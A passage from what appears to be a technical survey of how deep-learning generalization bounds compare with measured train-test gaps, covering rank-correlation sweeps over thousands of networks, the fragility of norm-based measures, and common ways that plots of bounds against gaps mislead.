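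For the two-layer network on CIFAR-10, Yang and Chaudhari print an error of 1.3%, but their losses give 2.9%.

The errors on CIFAR-10 look tiny because most of the test loss is training loss, which contributes the same amount to the estimate and to the measurement. Yang and Chaudhari stopped these three networks early, at a training loss of about 0.51. The gap was only 0.03 to 0.06, and the estimates of it were much less accurate. The next table shows two versions of the estimate, one that uses the measured spread of the gradients for ε and one that reconstructs that spread from the network's errors at the start of training.

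| Network and data | Training loss | Measured gap | Estimate from measured spread | Estimate from initial errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, 50,000 digits | 0.008 | 0.038 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| Two layers, CIFAR-10 | 0.516 | 0.063 | 0.070 | 0.075 |
| WRN-10-2, CIFAR-10 | 0.514 | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.070 |
| ViT-small, CIFAR-10 | 0.512 | 0.036 | 0.017 | 0.024 |
| Two layers, 2,000 digits, true labels | 0.030 | 0.117 | 0.132 | 0.130 |
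| Two layers, 2,000 digits, random labels | 0.046 | 1.372 | 1.532 | 0.501 |

For the transformer, the estimate from the measured spread is less than half the true gap, although the error in the test loss was only 3%. The 100 retrained copies gave a gap of 0.041, close to the measured 0.036, so most of the error comes from solving the equation numerically. Even so, the estimate is far closer to the true gap than the bounds of the previous two sections usually are.

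The estimate from the initial errors belongs to the main theorem of the paper. Yang and Chaudhari define the residual r(0) as the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's outputs at the start, one entry per output for each training example, divided by √n. They prove that

$$\Delta(t)=r(0)^{\top}K(t)\,r(0),$$

where the matrix K, which they call the effective Gram matrix, depends on the whole training run. The gap is small if r(0) lies mainly along directions in which K has small eigenvalues.

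They tested this on the 2,000 digits, with true and random labels. The 5% of directions with the smallest eigenvalues contained 87% of the squared length of r(0) with true labels and 8% with random labels. The average eigenvalue was 3.29 with true labels and 5.08 with random labels. Both differences suggest a larger gap for random labels, and the estimate rose from 0.130 to 0.501. But the actual gap with random labels, the case that first exposed the failure of older bounds, was 1.372, or 2.7 times the estimate.

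The retrained copies can also give too low a value even when the equation is not approximated. On five synthetic datasets of 2,000 Gaussian examples, the average over the copies was below the measured gap every time, by 13% to 51%. The inequality that places Δ above the gap holds for averages over many training sets and under assumptions about how the losses change with more data, so it does not guarantee that Δ is above the gap for a single training set.

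### What the equation needs

The equation cannot replace the retrained copies, because c is computed from them. The ratio c has Δ in its denominator, so measuring it at any time requires the weights of the runs with missing examples and the value of Δ at that time. Solving the equation with the measured c and ε then returns Δ, apart from numerical errors. The copies can also be used to estimate test loss directly by averaging their losses on the missing examples, which is a standard form of cross-validation.

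The close match between the curves therefore mainly confirms that cross-validation works and that the numerical solution is accurate. The measured c and ε also show that the gap stayed limited in these networks because neighbouring runs kept pulling together while the perturbation shrank. Stability proofs for non-convex losses cannot assume this, which accounts for much of their overestimate. A bound would need a lower limit on c proved before training the copies. Yang and Chaudhari show that if c never falls below a constant c* and ε never exceeds ε*, then Δ is at most ε*/c*. But their measured c decreases during training, so any such constant has to be small.

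Yang and Chaudhari's table also lists proved bounds from other papers, which shows how much accuracy has been lost so far in exchange for a guarantee. For a two-layer network with a fixed second layer, trained on 10,000 images from the two-class CIFAR-10 task, a 2019 bound by Arora and colleagues gave 0.6. The measured loss was 0.45, so the bound was 33% too high. Both figures are absolute loss, not cross-entropy. For networks trained by SGD on 55,000 digits in two classes, a 2022 bound by Wang and Ma gave a cross-entropy of 0.25. The table lists no measured loss for that network. Yang and Chaudhari's own two-layer network, trained on 50,000 digits by full-batch gradient descent, had a test loss of 0.045, so the 2022 bound is probably several times too large.

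## Comparisons across many trained networks

A curve over epochs shows only how one network changes during training. Someone choosing between two finished networks, one deeper and one trained with more dropout, needs to know whether the one with the smaller bound also has the smaller gap. Researchers test this by training hundreds or thousands of networks under different settings and checking how closely the ranking of the networks by each measure matches their ranking by gap.

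### Counting pairs in the right order

The usual score is Kendall's rank correlation, written τ. It looks at every pair of networks and counts the pair as correct if the network with the larger measure also has the larger gap:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{correct pairs}-\text{wrong pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Suppose four networks have gaps of 10, 12, 14 and 20 points, and a measure gives them the values 3, 5, 4 and 9. The measure orders five of the six pairs correctly and reverses the networks with gaps of 12 and 14, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A perfect ranking has τ = 1, a reversed one has τ = −1, and random values give τ = 0 on average. If there are no ties, the share of correct pairs is (1 + τ)/2, so τ = 0.5 means 75% of the pairs are in the right order.

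A measure can score well because of a single hyperparameter. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) describe a hypothetical measure that orders networks perfectly by depth and guesses when two networks have the same depth. It would reach τ = 0.362 on their collection of networks.

They therefore add a second score, Ψ, which compares only networks that differ in one setting, such as three networks that have different batch sizes and are otherwise identical. They compute τ within each such group, average over all groups for that setting, and then average over the settings. The measure that uses only depth has Ψ = 0.11.

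### A sweep of 2,187 networks

Jiang and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, using three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. They repeated the sweep of 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations five times and also ran it on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They trained more than 10,000 networks in total, and the results were consistent.

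Jiang and colleagues trained each network until its cross-entropy on the training set reached 0.01, and discarded the fewer than 5% that never got there. If they had stopped every run after the same number of epochs, the faster optimisers would have fitted the training data more closely, and the training loss alone would have predicted much of the gap. They also left out data augmentation, because augmented networks generalise better but often cannot reach a loss of 0.01. Any measure that picked up their higher training loss would have seemed to predict generalisation well. Even with the stopping rule, the final losses varied slightly around 0.01, and the training loss alone had τ = 0.149.

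The table shows some of the more than 40 measures they tested. The last two columns give the scores when only depth or only dropout varies.

| Measure | τ | Ψ | Depth only | Dropout only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.824 | 0.148 |
| Sharpness bound | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.816 | −0.359 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.934 | 0.270 |
| Gradient variance at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 | 0.141 | 0.119 |
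| Inverse of the margin | 0.124 | 0.121 | 0.758 | −0.593 |
| Length of the weight vector | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.330 | −0.516 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 | −0.909 | 0 |
| Distance from initialisation (Frobenius norm) | −0.263 | −0.341 | 0.526 | −0.833 |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.908 | −0.762 |
| True gap plus random noise of 2 points | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.717 | 0.657 |

The spectral bound, which is similar to the 2017 bound of Bartlett and colleagues, ordered only 23% of the pairs of networks correctly. Reversing its order would have made 77% correct, more than any other measure in the table. Depth explains much of this. The networks had 7, 13 or 25 convolutional layers, and the deeper ones usually had smaller train-test gaps, but the product of spectral norms in the bound grows with every added layer whose norm exceeds 1.

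More dropout usually reduced the gap, but it also increased the spectral bound, the distance from initialisation and the length of the weight vector. A theory in which larger weights mean more capacity predicts a larger gap. Jiang and colleagues suspected that weight decay was distorting the results for distance from initialisation, but its correlation with the gap remained negative among networks trained without weight decay.

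Sharpness did best. It measures the smallest disturbance to the trained weights that raises the training error to 10%. In the best version, each weight moves in proportion to its size. This version has a slightly higher Ψ than the true gap with 2 points of noise added, but it orders only 74% of all pairs correctly, compared with 86% for the noisy gap. Sharpness is only one ingredient of a PAC-Bayes bound, and the complete bounds built from it ranked networks no better than the original bounds.

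The variance of the gradients at the end of training was positively correlated with the gap for all seven settings, unlike most measures in the table, including the sharpness bound. It is related to the gradient sums in stability and information-theoretic bounds, but it uses only the final weights. Gradient variance measured after one epoch had a τ of only 0.070.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their sweep covered only relatively small convolutional networks, two image datasets, and seven of the many settings that affect generalisation.

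### The worst setting instead of the average

An average over settings can hide a complete failure in one of them. A measure that is always right in 99 settings and always wrong in the hundredth has an average error of 1%. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues argue that a theory should be judged by its worst prediction, and that sweeps should therefore report the worst case.

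"In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization" (Dziugaite et al., 2020) evaluates 24 measures on thousands of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with different widths, depths, learning rates and training-set sizes. Each comparison, called an environment, consists of two settings that differ in one respect, such as depth 2 and depth 3. Each setting has ten networks trained with different random seeds, which gives 100 pairs across the two settings. The sign-error is the share of these pairs that a measure ranks in the wrong order, with more weight on pairs whose train-test gaps differ more. The paper makes 1.6 million such evaluations in total.

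Every one of the 24 measures had at least one environment in which it was wrong for all the pairs. That is a severe standard, since one failure among many environments is enough, and Dziugaite and colleagues treat it as a starting point for finding out where each measure works. They found different patterns for different settings:

| What changes between the two networks | Result |
|---|---|
| Training-set size | Most measures are right, though a few norm-based bounds sometimes rise with more data |
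| Learning rate | Norm-based measures do better than the others |
| Depth | Many measures fail in most environments, while a few PAC-Bayes measures hold up in some |
| Width | Every measure fails almost completely in some environment |

Noise partly explains the result for width. These networks have so many parameters that changing the width hardly changes the gap, and most of the differences are smaller than the random variation in the measurements. Dziugaite and colleagues discarded environments where this was the case, which left 328 of 4,000 for width. Jiang and colleagues did not filter out noise in this way, so some of their scores for width may reflect chance.

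The two studies also disagree about whether any measure predicts the effect of depth on CIFAR-10. Jiang and colleagues found several that predicted it well, including the path norm, with a rank correlation of 0.934. Dziugaite and colleagues found none that did much better than chance, even on average. Most networks in the earlier sweep used dropout and none in the later one did, and the ranges of the settings also differed. A measure's rank correlation can therefore change a lot with the collection of networks used to compute it. Both studies still found that the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures of flatness did well on average and that measures based on spectral norms did badly.

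### Bounds that grow with more data

More training data reduces the gap, so a bound should fall as the number of examples n rises. The simplest bounds, which count parameters, are vacuous for large networks, but they fall as 1/√n because the number of parameters does not depend on the data. Norm-based bounds replace the parameter count with norms of the trained weights, which can change with n.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained networks with five layers of width 1,024 on MNIST, using SGD with a batch size of 1. They stopped training when the network classified 99% of the training examples with a margin of at least 10, so the margin in the bound is the same for every training set size.

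As the training set size n increased, test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), while the spectral margin bound and a related PAC-Bayes bound grew at least as fast as n^0.68. The bounds therefore became looser with more data. At these rates, 16 times as much data reduces test error to about 30% of its earlier value and makes the bounds at least 6.6 times larger, so the ratio of bound to error grows by a factor of about 22 or more.

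The bound grows because of the weights. The product of spectral norms grew in proportion to n, so this factor alone makes the bound grow as n^0.5 even after division by √n. The distance from initialisation grew at least as fast as n^0.4.

If SGD always finished near the same weights, a bound might be tighter if it measured distance from those weights instead of the initial ones. Nagarajan and Kolter tested this by training on two independent samples from the same initialisation, but the distance between the two sets of learned weights also grew with n. In Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, even two runs on the same examples in a different order ended further apart when n was larger. Yet networks on the straight line between the weights learned from two samples had about the same test error as the two endpoints. The distance therefore enlarges the bound without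 any corresponding change in how well the networks generalise.

Nagarajan also varied the set-up to see how far the problem extends:

| Set-up | Bound changes as | Test error changes as | Bound after 16 times the data | Test error after 16 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five layers, batch size 1 | n^0.68 | n^(−0.43) | 6.6 times | 0.30 times |
| The same, with the median margin in the bound | n^0.48 | n^(−0.43) | 3.8 times | 0.30 times |
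| Batch size 32 | n^(−0.23) | n^(−0.44) | 0.53 times | 0.30 times |
| One hidden layer of width 50,000, batch size 1 | n^(−0.066) | n^(−0.35) | 0.83 times | 0.38 times |

Using the median margin makes the bound smaller, but it counts half the training examples as errors, so the bound on the error rate is at least 50%. With larger batches or a single hidden layer, the bounds fall as the number of training examples n grows, though more slowly than the error. They therefore do not always grow with n, and they grow most when SGD is noisiest. At a fixed 16,384 examples, smaller batches reduced the test error but increased the bounds by a couple of orders of magnitude. With a squared loss, the norms still grew at least as fast as n^0.3.

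Nagarajan tested one further explanation for why the bounds grow, which he calls pseudo-overfitting. A network might raise its outputs sharply in a tiny region around each training example without moving the boundary between classes. Its training margins would then be much larger than its test margins, however much data it had. Margin-based bounds of this type also limit the difference between the two margins, so they could not fall if that difference stayed large. But the measured difference fell as n^(−0.33), so pseudo-overfitting does not explain why the bounds grow.

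Dziugaite and colleagues found the same kind of growth in their sweep, mostly for shallow, narrow networks and bounds based on Frobenius norms. The average sign-error for training-set size was usually low, so reporting only the average would probably have hidden this growth.

### Equal test error, different values

A norm can be informative under one training procedure and misleading under another. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with the support vector machine, a linear classifier that fits the training data with the smallest possible weight vector while giving every example a margin of at least 1. If the classes are close together, the weights have to be larger, so their length reflects how hard the problem is. This holds only because the algorithm always chooses the shortest vector that meets the margin requirement. Doubling the weights after training leaves the predictions unchanged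 but doubles a bound proportional to their length.

Zhang and Louis examined how much ordinary changes to training can disturb measures in this way. They call a measure fragile if a small change in training alters its size or its trend a lot while the test error barely moves. Their main example is the path norm of ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, computed for training sets of 100 to 50,000 images:

| Optimiser and learning rate | Path norm as the training set grows |
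|---|---|
| SGD with momentum, 0.01 | starts near 100,000 and falls steadily |
| Adam, 0.01 | is near 0.1 and both rises and falls |
| Adam, 0.001 | starts between 100,000 and 1,000,000 and falls by four orders of magnitude |

The test error was similar in all three cases. The trend with label noise was just as unstable. On a two-class version of FashionMNIST with 10,000 images, SGD with momentum and a learning rate of 0.001 gave path norms between 10,000 and 100,000, which fell as the share of wrong labels rose. With a learning rate of 0.1, the path norms were close to zero and rose with the share of wrong labels.

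Zhang and Louis suggest that each optimiser favours a different solution among the many that fit the data. They rely on their own result for linear regression, where training picks the solution with the smallest ℓ_p norm. The ℓ_r norm of that solution keeps changing steadily with n if r is below 2(p − 1) and levels off if r is above it. The sum of absolute weights (r = 1) therefore keeps changing if training minimises the Euclidean norm (p = 2), but levels off if p is 1.25. Something similar may plausibly happen in ResNet-50, but the experiments don't establish it.

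Two networks with similar test errors may still compute different functions, so these comparisons do not rule out real differences between optimisers. Changing the training schedule can avoid this problem. By a theorem on exponentially growing learning rates, the weights of a scale-independent network can grow without changing the function it computes. Multiplying these weights by c divides the gradient by c, so a learning rate c² times as large makes the same relative change to the weights.

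Zhang and Louis tested the schedule on a fully connected network trained on MNIST, with normalisation after every hidden layer and a frozen last layer. As they increased the growth factor, the path norms and PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude, both with and without weight decay, while the test error hardly changed.

### Different data, equal values

The opposite failure occurs when a measure stays the same although the problem becomes harder. Zhang and Louis tested a PAC-Bayes measure that many researchers consider one of the most reliable. It is

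$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{\|w\|^2}{4\sigma^2}+\ln\frac{n}{\delta}+10},$$

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector and σ is the amount of random noise that the weights tolerate. Apart from n, the training data can affect this formula only through ‖w‖ and σ.

With ResNet-50 and the same settings, the measure had nearly the same value for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 at each training-set size, although their test errors clearly differed. Under SGD with a learning rate of 0.01, it stayed between 12 and 13 however many labels were wrong. Under Adam, it rose from about 3.6 to 4.7 as the number of wrong labels increased, so the choice of optimiser affected it more than the labels did.

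In another test, Zhang and Louis rearranged the pixels of MNIST images. Rearranging the training images and the test images independently destroys what a network could learn from one and use on the other. These are the results for ResNet-50 with 10,000 training images:

| Pixels | Optimiser | Test error | Path norm | PAC-Bayes measure | Marginal-likelihood bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | SGD | 2.2% | 2,980 | 15.4 | 10.1% |
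| Original | Adam | 1.6% | 0.173 | 4.5 | 10.1% |
| Rearranged independently | SGD | 46.0% | 117 | 13.8 | 50.4% |
| Rearranged independently | Adam | 43.7% | 0.081 | 4.2 | 50.4% |

The test error rose to near that of random guessing, but the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measure both fell. The bound of Valle-Pérez and Louis, in the last column, rose with the test error. It depends on how likely a network with random weights is to fit the training labels, not on the trained weights, so it has the same value for SGD and Adam and cannot explain any difference between them.

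### Scores for instability

Zhang and Louis also quantified fragility. They took pairs of networks with the same architecture and dataset whose test errors differed by at most 1 percentage point, computed the difference between the logarithms of the measure for each pair, and took the median over all pairs. A score of 0.69 means that the measure typically differs by a factor of two between networks with similar test errors.

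The runs covered FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, three architectures, seven learning rates, two optimisers and two stopping rules, with eight random seeds for each combination. The table shows the median over the six dataset-architecture pairs.

| Measure | Instability score | Typical factor between equally good networks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0 | 1 |
| PAC-Bayes measure, noise relative to weight size | 0.084 | 1.09 |
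| Inverse of the margin | 0.207 | 1.2 |
| PAC-Bayes measure, equal noise for all weights | 0.516 | 1.7 |
| Length of the weight vector | 0.895 | 2.4 |
| Path norm | 1.073 | 2.9 |
| Distance from initialisation (Frobenius norm) | 1.405 | 4.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | 65.5 | about 10²⁸ |

A second score subtracts the variation between runs that differ only in their random seed. For most of these measures it is about as high as the first score, so the instability comes mainly from the settings. The path norm's median factor is 2.9, so the differences of several orders of magnitude in the ResNet-50 examples are extreme cases.

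The score for the product of spectral norms is so large because the measure multiplies norms over many layers. For DenseNet-121 on FashionMNIST, the score is 190, or a factor of about 10⁸³. A 4.8-fold difference in the norm of each of 121 layers would change the product by about that much. The score also depends on how the measure is written, since taking the square root of any measure halves its score without changing how it ranks networks. Scores are therefore easier to compare between measures with similar formulas.

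Stability alone does not make a measure useful. The number of parameters has a perfect stability score, but Jiang and colleagues found that it ranked networks backwards. Zhang and Louis make the same point about their own scores.

They also answer three objections, one of which is that a good measure should respond to the optimiser, since the optimiser affects which function the network learns. They agree, and object only to measures that change a lot when the predictions and the test error do not. Their schedule experiment is the best support for this narrower claim, because in theory the networks it compares learn identical functions.

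Another objection is that newer measures already correct for the size of the weights. Zhang and Louis reply that they still found reversals in corrected versions, such as the path norm divided by the margin. But their own results partly support the objection. Making the noise relative to each weight's size reduced the PAC-Bayes score from 0.516 to 0.084, although this version was less stable for deeper networks on FashionMNIST.

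The last objection concerns the marginal-likelihood bound that Zhang and Louis present as a better example. They evaluate it with a Gaussian process, which approximates an infinitely wide network and leaves out effects of training that may matter in practice, so the bound's stability may come from ignoring those effects. They accept this and describe the bound as a reference for testing other measures. They recommend repeating the tests wherever the approximation is poor.

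### Sweeps since 2025

Recent sweeps have mostly tested measures of the loss's curvature around the trained weights. *Flatness After All?* (2025) reports some of the highest correlations with the train-test gap. Its best measure is a soft rank, roughly the number of directions in which the loss curves more than a chosen amount. The soft rank reached τ = 0.84, which means that it put about 92% of pairs of networks in the right order. Two approximations of the curvature that take less computation reached 0.78 and 0.68. The correlations weakened as the networks overfitted more, especially for the soft rank. This is a serious limitation because users most need to detect large gaps.

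*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) also reports strong rank correlations, on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and on other tasks. The measure uses Rényi entropy, a family of entropies with an adjustable parameter α, and the comparison shows results for the α that gives the highest correlation. Choosing α this way uses the measured gaps, so it favours the new measure over competitors with no adjustable parameter. A fairer test would choose α on one set of networks and compute the correlation on another.

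Other recent results depend heavily on the architecture. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) tests a flatness measure on CIFAR-10 with four learning rates, three batch sizes and two optimisers. The measure's Pearson correlation with the gap was 0.491 for DenseNet-121 but only 0.076 for VGG-16, where it accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the gap. The paper treats the two positive correlations as evidence that the measure captures something fundamental about generalisation. But if each of the 24 settings contributed one network, a correlation of 0.076 could easily have arisen by chance.

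The correlation between a measure and the gap can change sign with the size of the network relative to the dataset. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) estimates the gap from the ratio of gradient noise to curvature, using a criterion from classical statistics. On a small version of MNIST, τ was negative for three of four small networks (−0.313, −0.440 and −0.137) and 0.238 for the fourth. The correlation was high for networks with many more parameters than training examples, which are close to the neural tangent kernel regime, where a very wide network behaves almost like a linear model during training. Jiang and colleagues' finding that gradient variance is associated with larger gaps may therefore not apply to small networks.

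One response is to combine measures, as *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) does by testing how well a measure of sharpness and a measure of complexity together account for the gap in loss. It counts how often networks violate the expected order, and it fits a linear regression to find the share of the variation in the gap that the pair explains and the sign of each measure's contribution. A negative sign means that a higher value of that measure goes with a smaller gap once the other measure is taken into account, the opposite of what is expected. The study includes only networks with a small training loss, and it repeats the analysis on collections that mix networks from different sources, where earlier measures have often failed.

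*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) extends the ranking test to data that differ from the training distribution. It uses the score Ψ to compare each measure with the ordinary gap on CIFAR-10 and with the drop in accuracy on corrupted and perturbed versions of the test images. The bounds in the earlier sections assume that test and training examples come from the same distribution, so they give no guarantee here, and a measure that ranks networks correctly on clean images may misrank them on corrupted ones.

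## How a comparison of bound and gap can mislead

A plot of a bound beside a measured gap can mislead even when the theorem and the measurements are both correct. Often the plot shows only part of the bound, or the theorem bounds a different gap from the one plotted. Most of these faults make the bound look closer to the gap than it is, and one figure can contain several of them.

### Terms missing from the plot

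Chen and colleagues plot only Γ and leave out the remainder and the confidence term of their theorem. In their first experiment, on n = 4,000 images of cats and dogs, the confidence term is 0.12. The remainder is of order √(T/n), which is 0.14 for the run's T = 80 units of training time, before multiplying by the unstated constants. Even with a constant of 1, the two missing terms would raise the curve by 0.26.

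The omission is more serious for SGD. There the theorem has a single remainder of order T/√n, where T is the number of batches, and the proof shows what it contains. One part is a confidence term that grows with T:

$$3\sqrt{\frac{T\ln n+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The proof bounds the fall in loss during each batch by one of n possible values, then takes a union bound over all combinations. T batches have n^T combinations, whose logarithm is T ln n. With 50,000 examples and batches of 128, the resulting term in the bound is 0.62 after one epoch. During the third epoch it passes 1, the maximum loss the theorem allows, and it reaches 4.4 after 50 epochs, the length of the ResNet-18 run.

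The other part brings back the worst-case constant L. The proof must cover training sets other than the actual one, so at every step it adds L² per example to the squared gradient norms in Γ. With a measured value of 0.05 and L² = 100, as in the earlier examples, the number under the square root rises from 0.05 to at least 100.05, which makes Γ about 45 times larger.

Calling a quantity a proxy can keep readers from mistaking it for a bound. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026), which covers losses computed on whole sets of examples, estimates its bound for a linear classifier of flight data. For a vision transformer on face images, it plots a simpler quantity and calls it a proxy. The proxy stays above the measured gap, but this doesn't make it a bound, because a large enough multiple of any positive number would too.

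### Constants set to 1 and curves moved together

Many theorems state a bound only up to a constant, so a plot that sets the constant to 1 puts the curve at an arbitrary height. In the ten-layer example, leaving out the constants and logarithms of the spectral margin bound would make it about 5,900 times too small. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, list several norm-based bounds whose universal constants cannot be computed. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) proves one bound that contains unknown quantities and another that can be computed from the training set alone. It recommends the computable bound as a certificate for a model, not as a way to understand generalisation.

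The factors that authors leave out of a bound often vary between networks or epochs. Leaving out a factor changes only the size of the bound if the factor is the same for every network and epoch. The spectral margin bound contains ln(2W), which is 7.6 for a width W of 1,000 and 11.8 for a width of 65,536, so dropping it hides a 55% increase. The factor that Fu and colleagues left out of their plots grows late in training, so leaving it out also changes the shape of the curve.

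Rescaling has a similar effect. In the figure by Bartlett and colleagues, the curves for random labels meet only because of the rescaling. It does not force the curves for true labels to meet, so those curves still provide a test.

If each run has its own scaling factor, rescaling a bound no longer tests whether it follows the gap. Suppose the gap is 14 points on true labels and 90 on random labels, while a bound gives 1,000 and 1,200. A single factor chosen to match the gap on random labels turns the 1,000 into 75, far above 14, which shows that the bound doesn't follow the gap. Separate factors would make the bound match both gaps exactly and hide this failure.

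### A maximum estimated from a sample

The largest gradient norm seen during training is at most the parameter Lipschitz constant L. Using it in place of L in the theorem may therefore give a number smaller than the bound, and the theorem's guarantee does not apply to that number.

Consider a linear classifier with inputs of length 1 and the logistic loss. At an example with margin m, the gradient has norm 1/(1 + exp(m)). Training starts from zero weights, where every margin is 0 and every gradient norm is 0.5. If training then raises every training margin to 5, the norms fall to 0.0067. A new example misclassified with margin −5 has a gradient norm of 0.993. The largest norm seen during training is 0.5, about half of that, so using it to estimate the Lipschitz constant L makes a bound proportional to L² about four times too small. Measuring training gradients only at the end would underestimate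 L² by a factor of about 22,000.

The input Lipschitz constant has the same problem. Khromov and Singh could measure the 6% shortfall for their points in a square only because a square is small enough to sample densely.

*Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport* (2021) contains a more extreme case. Its bound uses the margin divided by the length of the margin's gradient with respect to the network's internal features. In a ReLU network the margin is piecewise linear, so this ratio has a slope of about 1 within each piece, and the estimated Lipschitz constant is about 1 whatever the network has learned. But the gradient's length jumps at the border between two pieces. If the margin there is 6 and the gradient's length goes from 1 to 3, the ratio drops abruptly from 6 to 2, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. The paper notes that estimating the constant from below leaves an extra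 positive term in the bound.

Stability constants are also maxima. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, observe that proved limits on these constants give vacuous bounds even for small networks, while numerical approximations give informative values without a guarantee. *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025) estimates a stability parameter numerically and finds bounds about ten times the measured worst-case gap. That is close for a bound of this type, but the estimate may be lower than the true parameter, in which case the true bound would be looser. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker instead compute ranges that provably contain every weight that training could reach if one example were replaced.

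### Different losses on the same axes

Chen and colleagues prove their theorem for losses between 0 and 1, but their experiment on cats and dogs uses the logistic loss, which has no upper limit. If a loss lies between 0 and M, one can divide it by M, apply the theorem and multiply the result by M, which makes the confidence term M times larger.

A cap on the loss makes M finite. Bazinet and colleagues smooth the predicted probabilities so that none can reach zero, which caps cross-entropy at ln(1,000C) for C classes, or 9.21 for ten classes and 7.6 for two. With two classes, this cap raises the confidence term for 4,000 examples from 0.12 to 0.9. Random guessing between two classes has a loss of only 0.69, so the bound would exceed it, and be vacuous, even if Γ were zero.

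Chen and colleagues also compare Γ, which belongs to a bound on a loss, with the spectral margin bound, which bounds the error rate, so the ratio of the two has no clear meaning. A bound on the cross-entropy loss can be converted into a bound on the error rate. When a network predicts the wrong label, it gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy on that example is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The error rate is therefore at most the population loss divided by 0.69. If the training loss is 0.01 and the gap in cross-entropy is at most 0.1, the error rate is at most 16%. A bound on the error rate doesn't bound the loss, because one confident mistake can have an arbitrarily large loss.

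Margin bounds can also mislead because they count training examples with small margins as errors. Suppose a network classifies every training example correctly, but 10% of them have margins below γ. The bound on the gap in error rate is then the complexity term plus 10 percentage points, so plotting only the complexity term understates the bound by 10 points.

### Averages, noisy networks and single runs

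According to *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2018), most notions of stability limit only the average gap over training sets or its second moment, so a single run can't confirm or refute such a bound. Suppose the gap is normally distributed over training sets, with a mean of 4 points and a standard deviation of 3, and a theorem correctly limits the mean to 5. The measured gap would still be above 5 in 37% of runs.

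A bound on the expected gap should be compared with the average gap over independent training sets. Retraining with new random seeds does not provide this average, because the training images stay the same. Researchers usually train on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, so they have no second training set of that size. They could split the images into five sets of 10,000, but the gap is larger with 10,000 examples than with 50,000.

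A paper's theory and experiments can also concern different quantities. Yang and Chaudhari relate Δ to the gap only on average, but they study their differential equation for a single training set because the averaged equation is hard to analyse.

Moving from one training set to the average has a price even when every number is exact. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker certify how stable training is on the observed set, but other sets may be less stable. Their theorem therefore takes the largest stability constant over all possible training sets, after reducing each one according to how many examples separate that set from the observed one. It then multiplies the result by a factor that depends on the rate of reduction. If each differing example reduces the constant by a factor of exp(−1/√n), the multiplier at 95% confidence is

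$$\exp\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln 20}+\tfrac18\right)\approx 3.9 .$$

This result still limits only the expected gap.

Bounds for noisy networks can also mislead when they are compared with the test error of an ordinary network. Bazinet and colleagues trained an image classifier with random noise in its weights on CIFAR-10 and certified that its average error was at most 14.0%. Its test error was 11.3%, so the certificate is fairly tight. An ordinary ResNet18 had a test error of 5.8%. The certificate does not cover that network, so the ratio of 2.4 between 14.0% and 5.8% does not measure how loose the bound is. To extend the certificate to the ordinary network, Bazinet and colleagues add an upper limit on how much the two networks' errors differ on images that neither saw in training. This gives a certificate of 28.1%, or 4.8 times the ordinary network's test error.

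They point out a related problem with some information-theoretic bounds. The experimenter draws 2n examples and trains on half of them, and the bound applies to the loss on the other half, not to the population loss.

### A theorem about another training procedure

Under gradient flow, the summed squared norm of the training gradient equals the fall in training loss, so either can go into Γ. With real steps the two versions differ. On a quadratic loss with curvature β, a step of size η lowers the loss by

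$$\eta\left(1-\frac{\eta\beta}{2}\right)\|\nabla R_S\|^2$$

instead of η‖∇R_S‖². If ηβ = 1, the loss falls by only half as much as the identity predicts. If ηβ = 2, the weights jump back and forth between two points, the loss stays the same, and the version of Γ that uses the fall in loss is zero although the gradients never shrink. Chen and colleagues name large learning rates as a direction for future work.

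Batch normalisation breaks two other assumptions. During training, the prediction for one image depends on the other images in its batch, so the loss on a single example no longer depends only on the weights and that example. Normalisation also makes the output independent of the scale of the weights before it, so the gradient grows without limit as those weights approach zero. As a result, neither L nor the smoothness β is finite over the whole weight space. Ma and colleagues removed L from their bound for homogeneous networks, but they still assume a bounded, smooth loss.

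Data augmentation can also mislead, because crops of one photograph are not independent examples. If an experimenter makes ten crops of each CIFAR-10 image and sets n to 500,000, the confidence term for gradient flow falls from 0.037 to 0.013, even though the crops add no new information about the distribution. A valid calculation keeps n at 50,000 and treats the average loss over an image's crops as the loss on that image. The measured gap must then use the same averaged loss for test images.

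### Test noise, repeated checks and the stopping point

The measured gap is uncertain too. A test error of 14% on 10,000 images has a sampling uncertainty of about ±0.7 points at 95% confidence. CIFAR-10 has only 2,000 test images of cats and dogs, so a 30% error on those two classes is uncertain by ±2 points. Cross-entropy can be noisier because a few confident mistakes contribute much of the loss. If 1% of 10,000 test images each have a loss of 10 and the rest have almost none, the test loss is 0.10 with an uncertainty of ±0.02.

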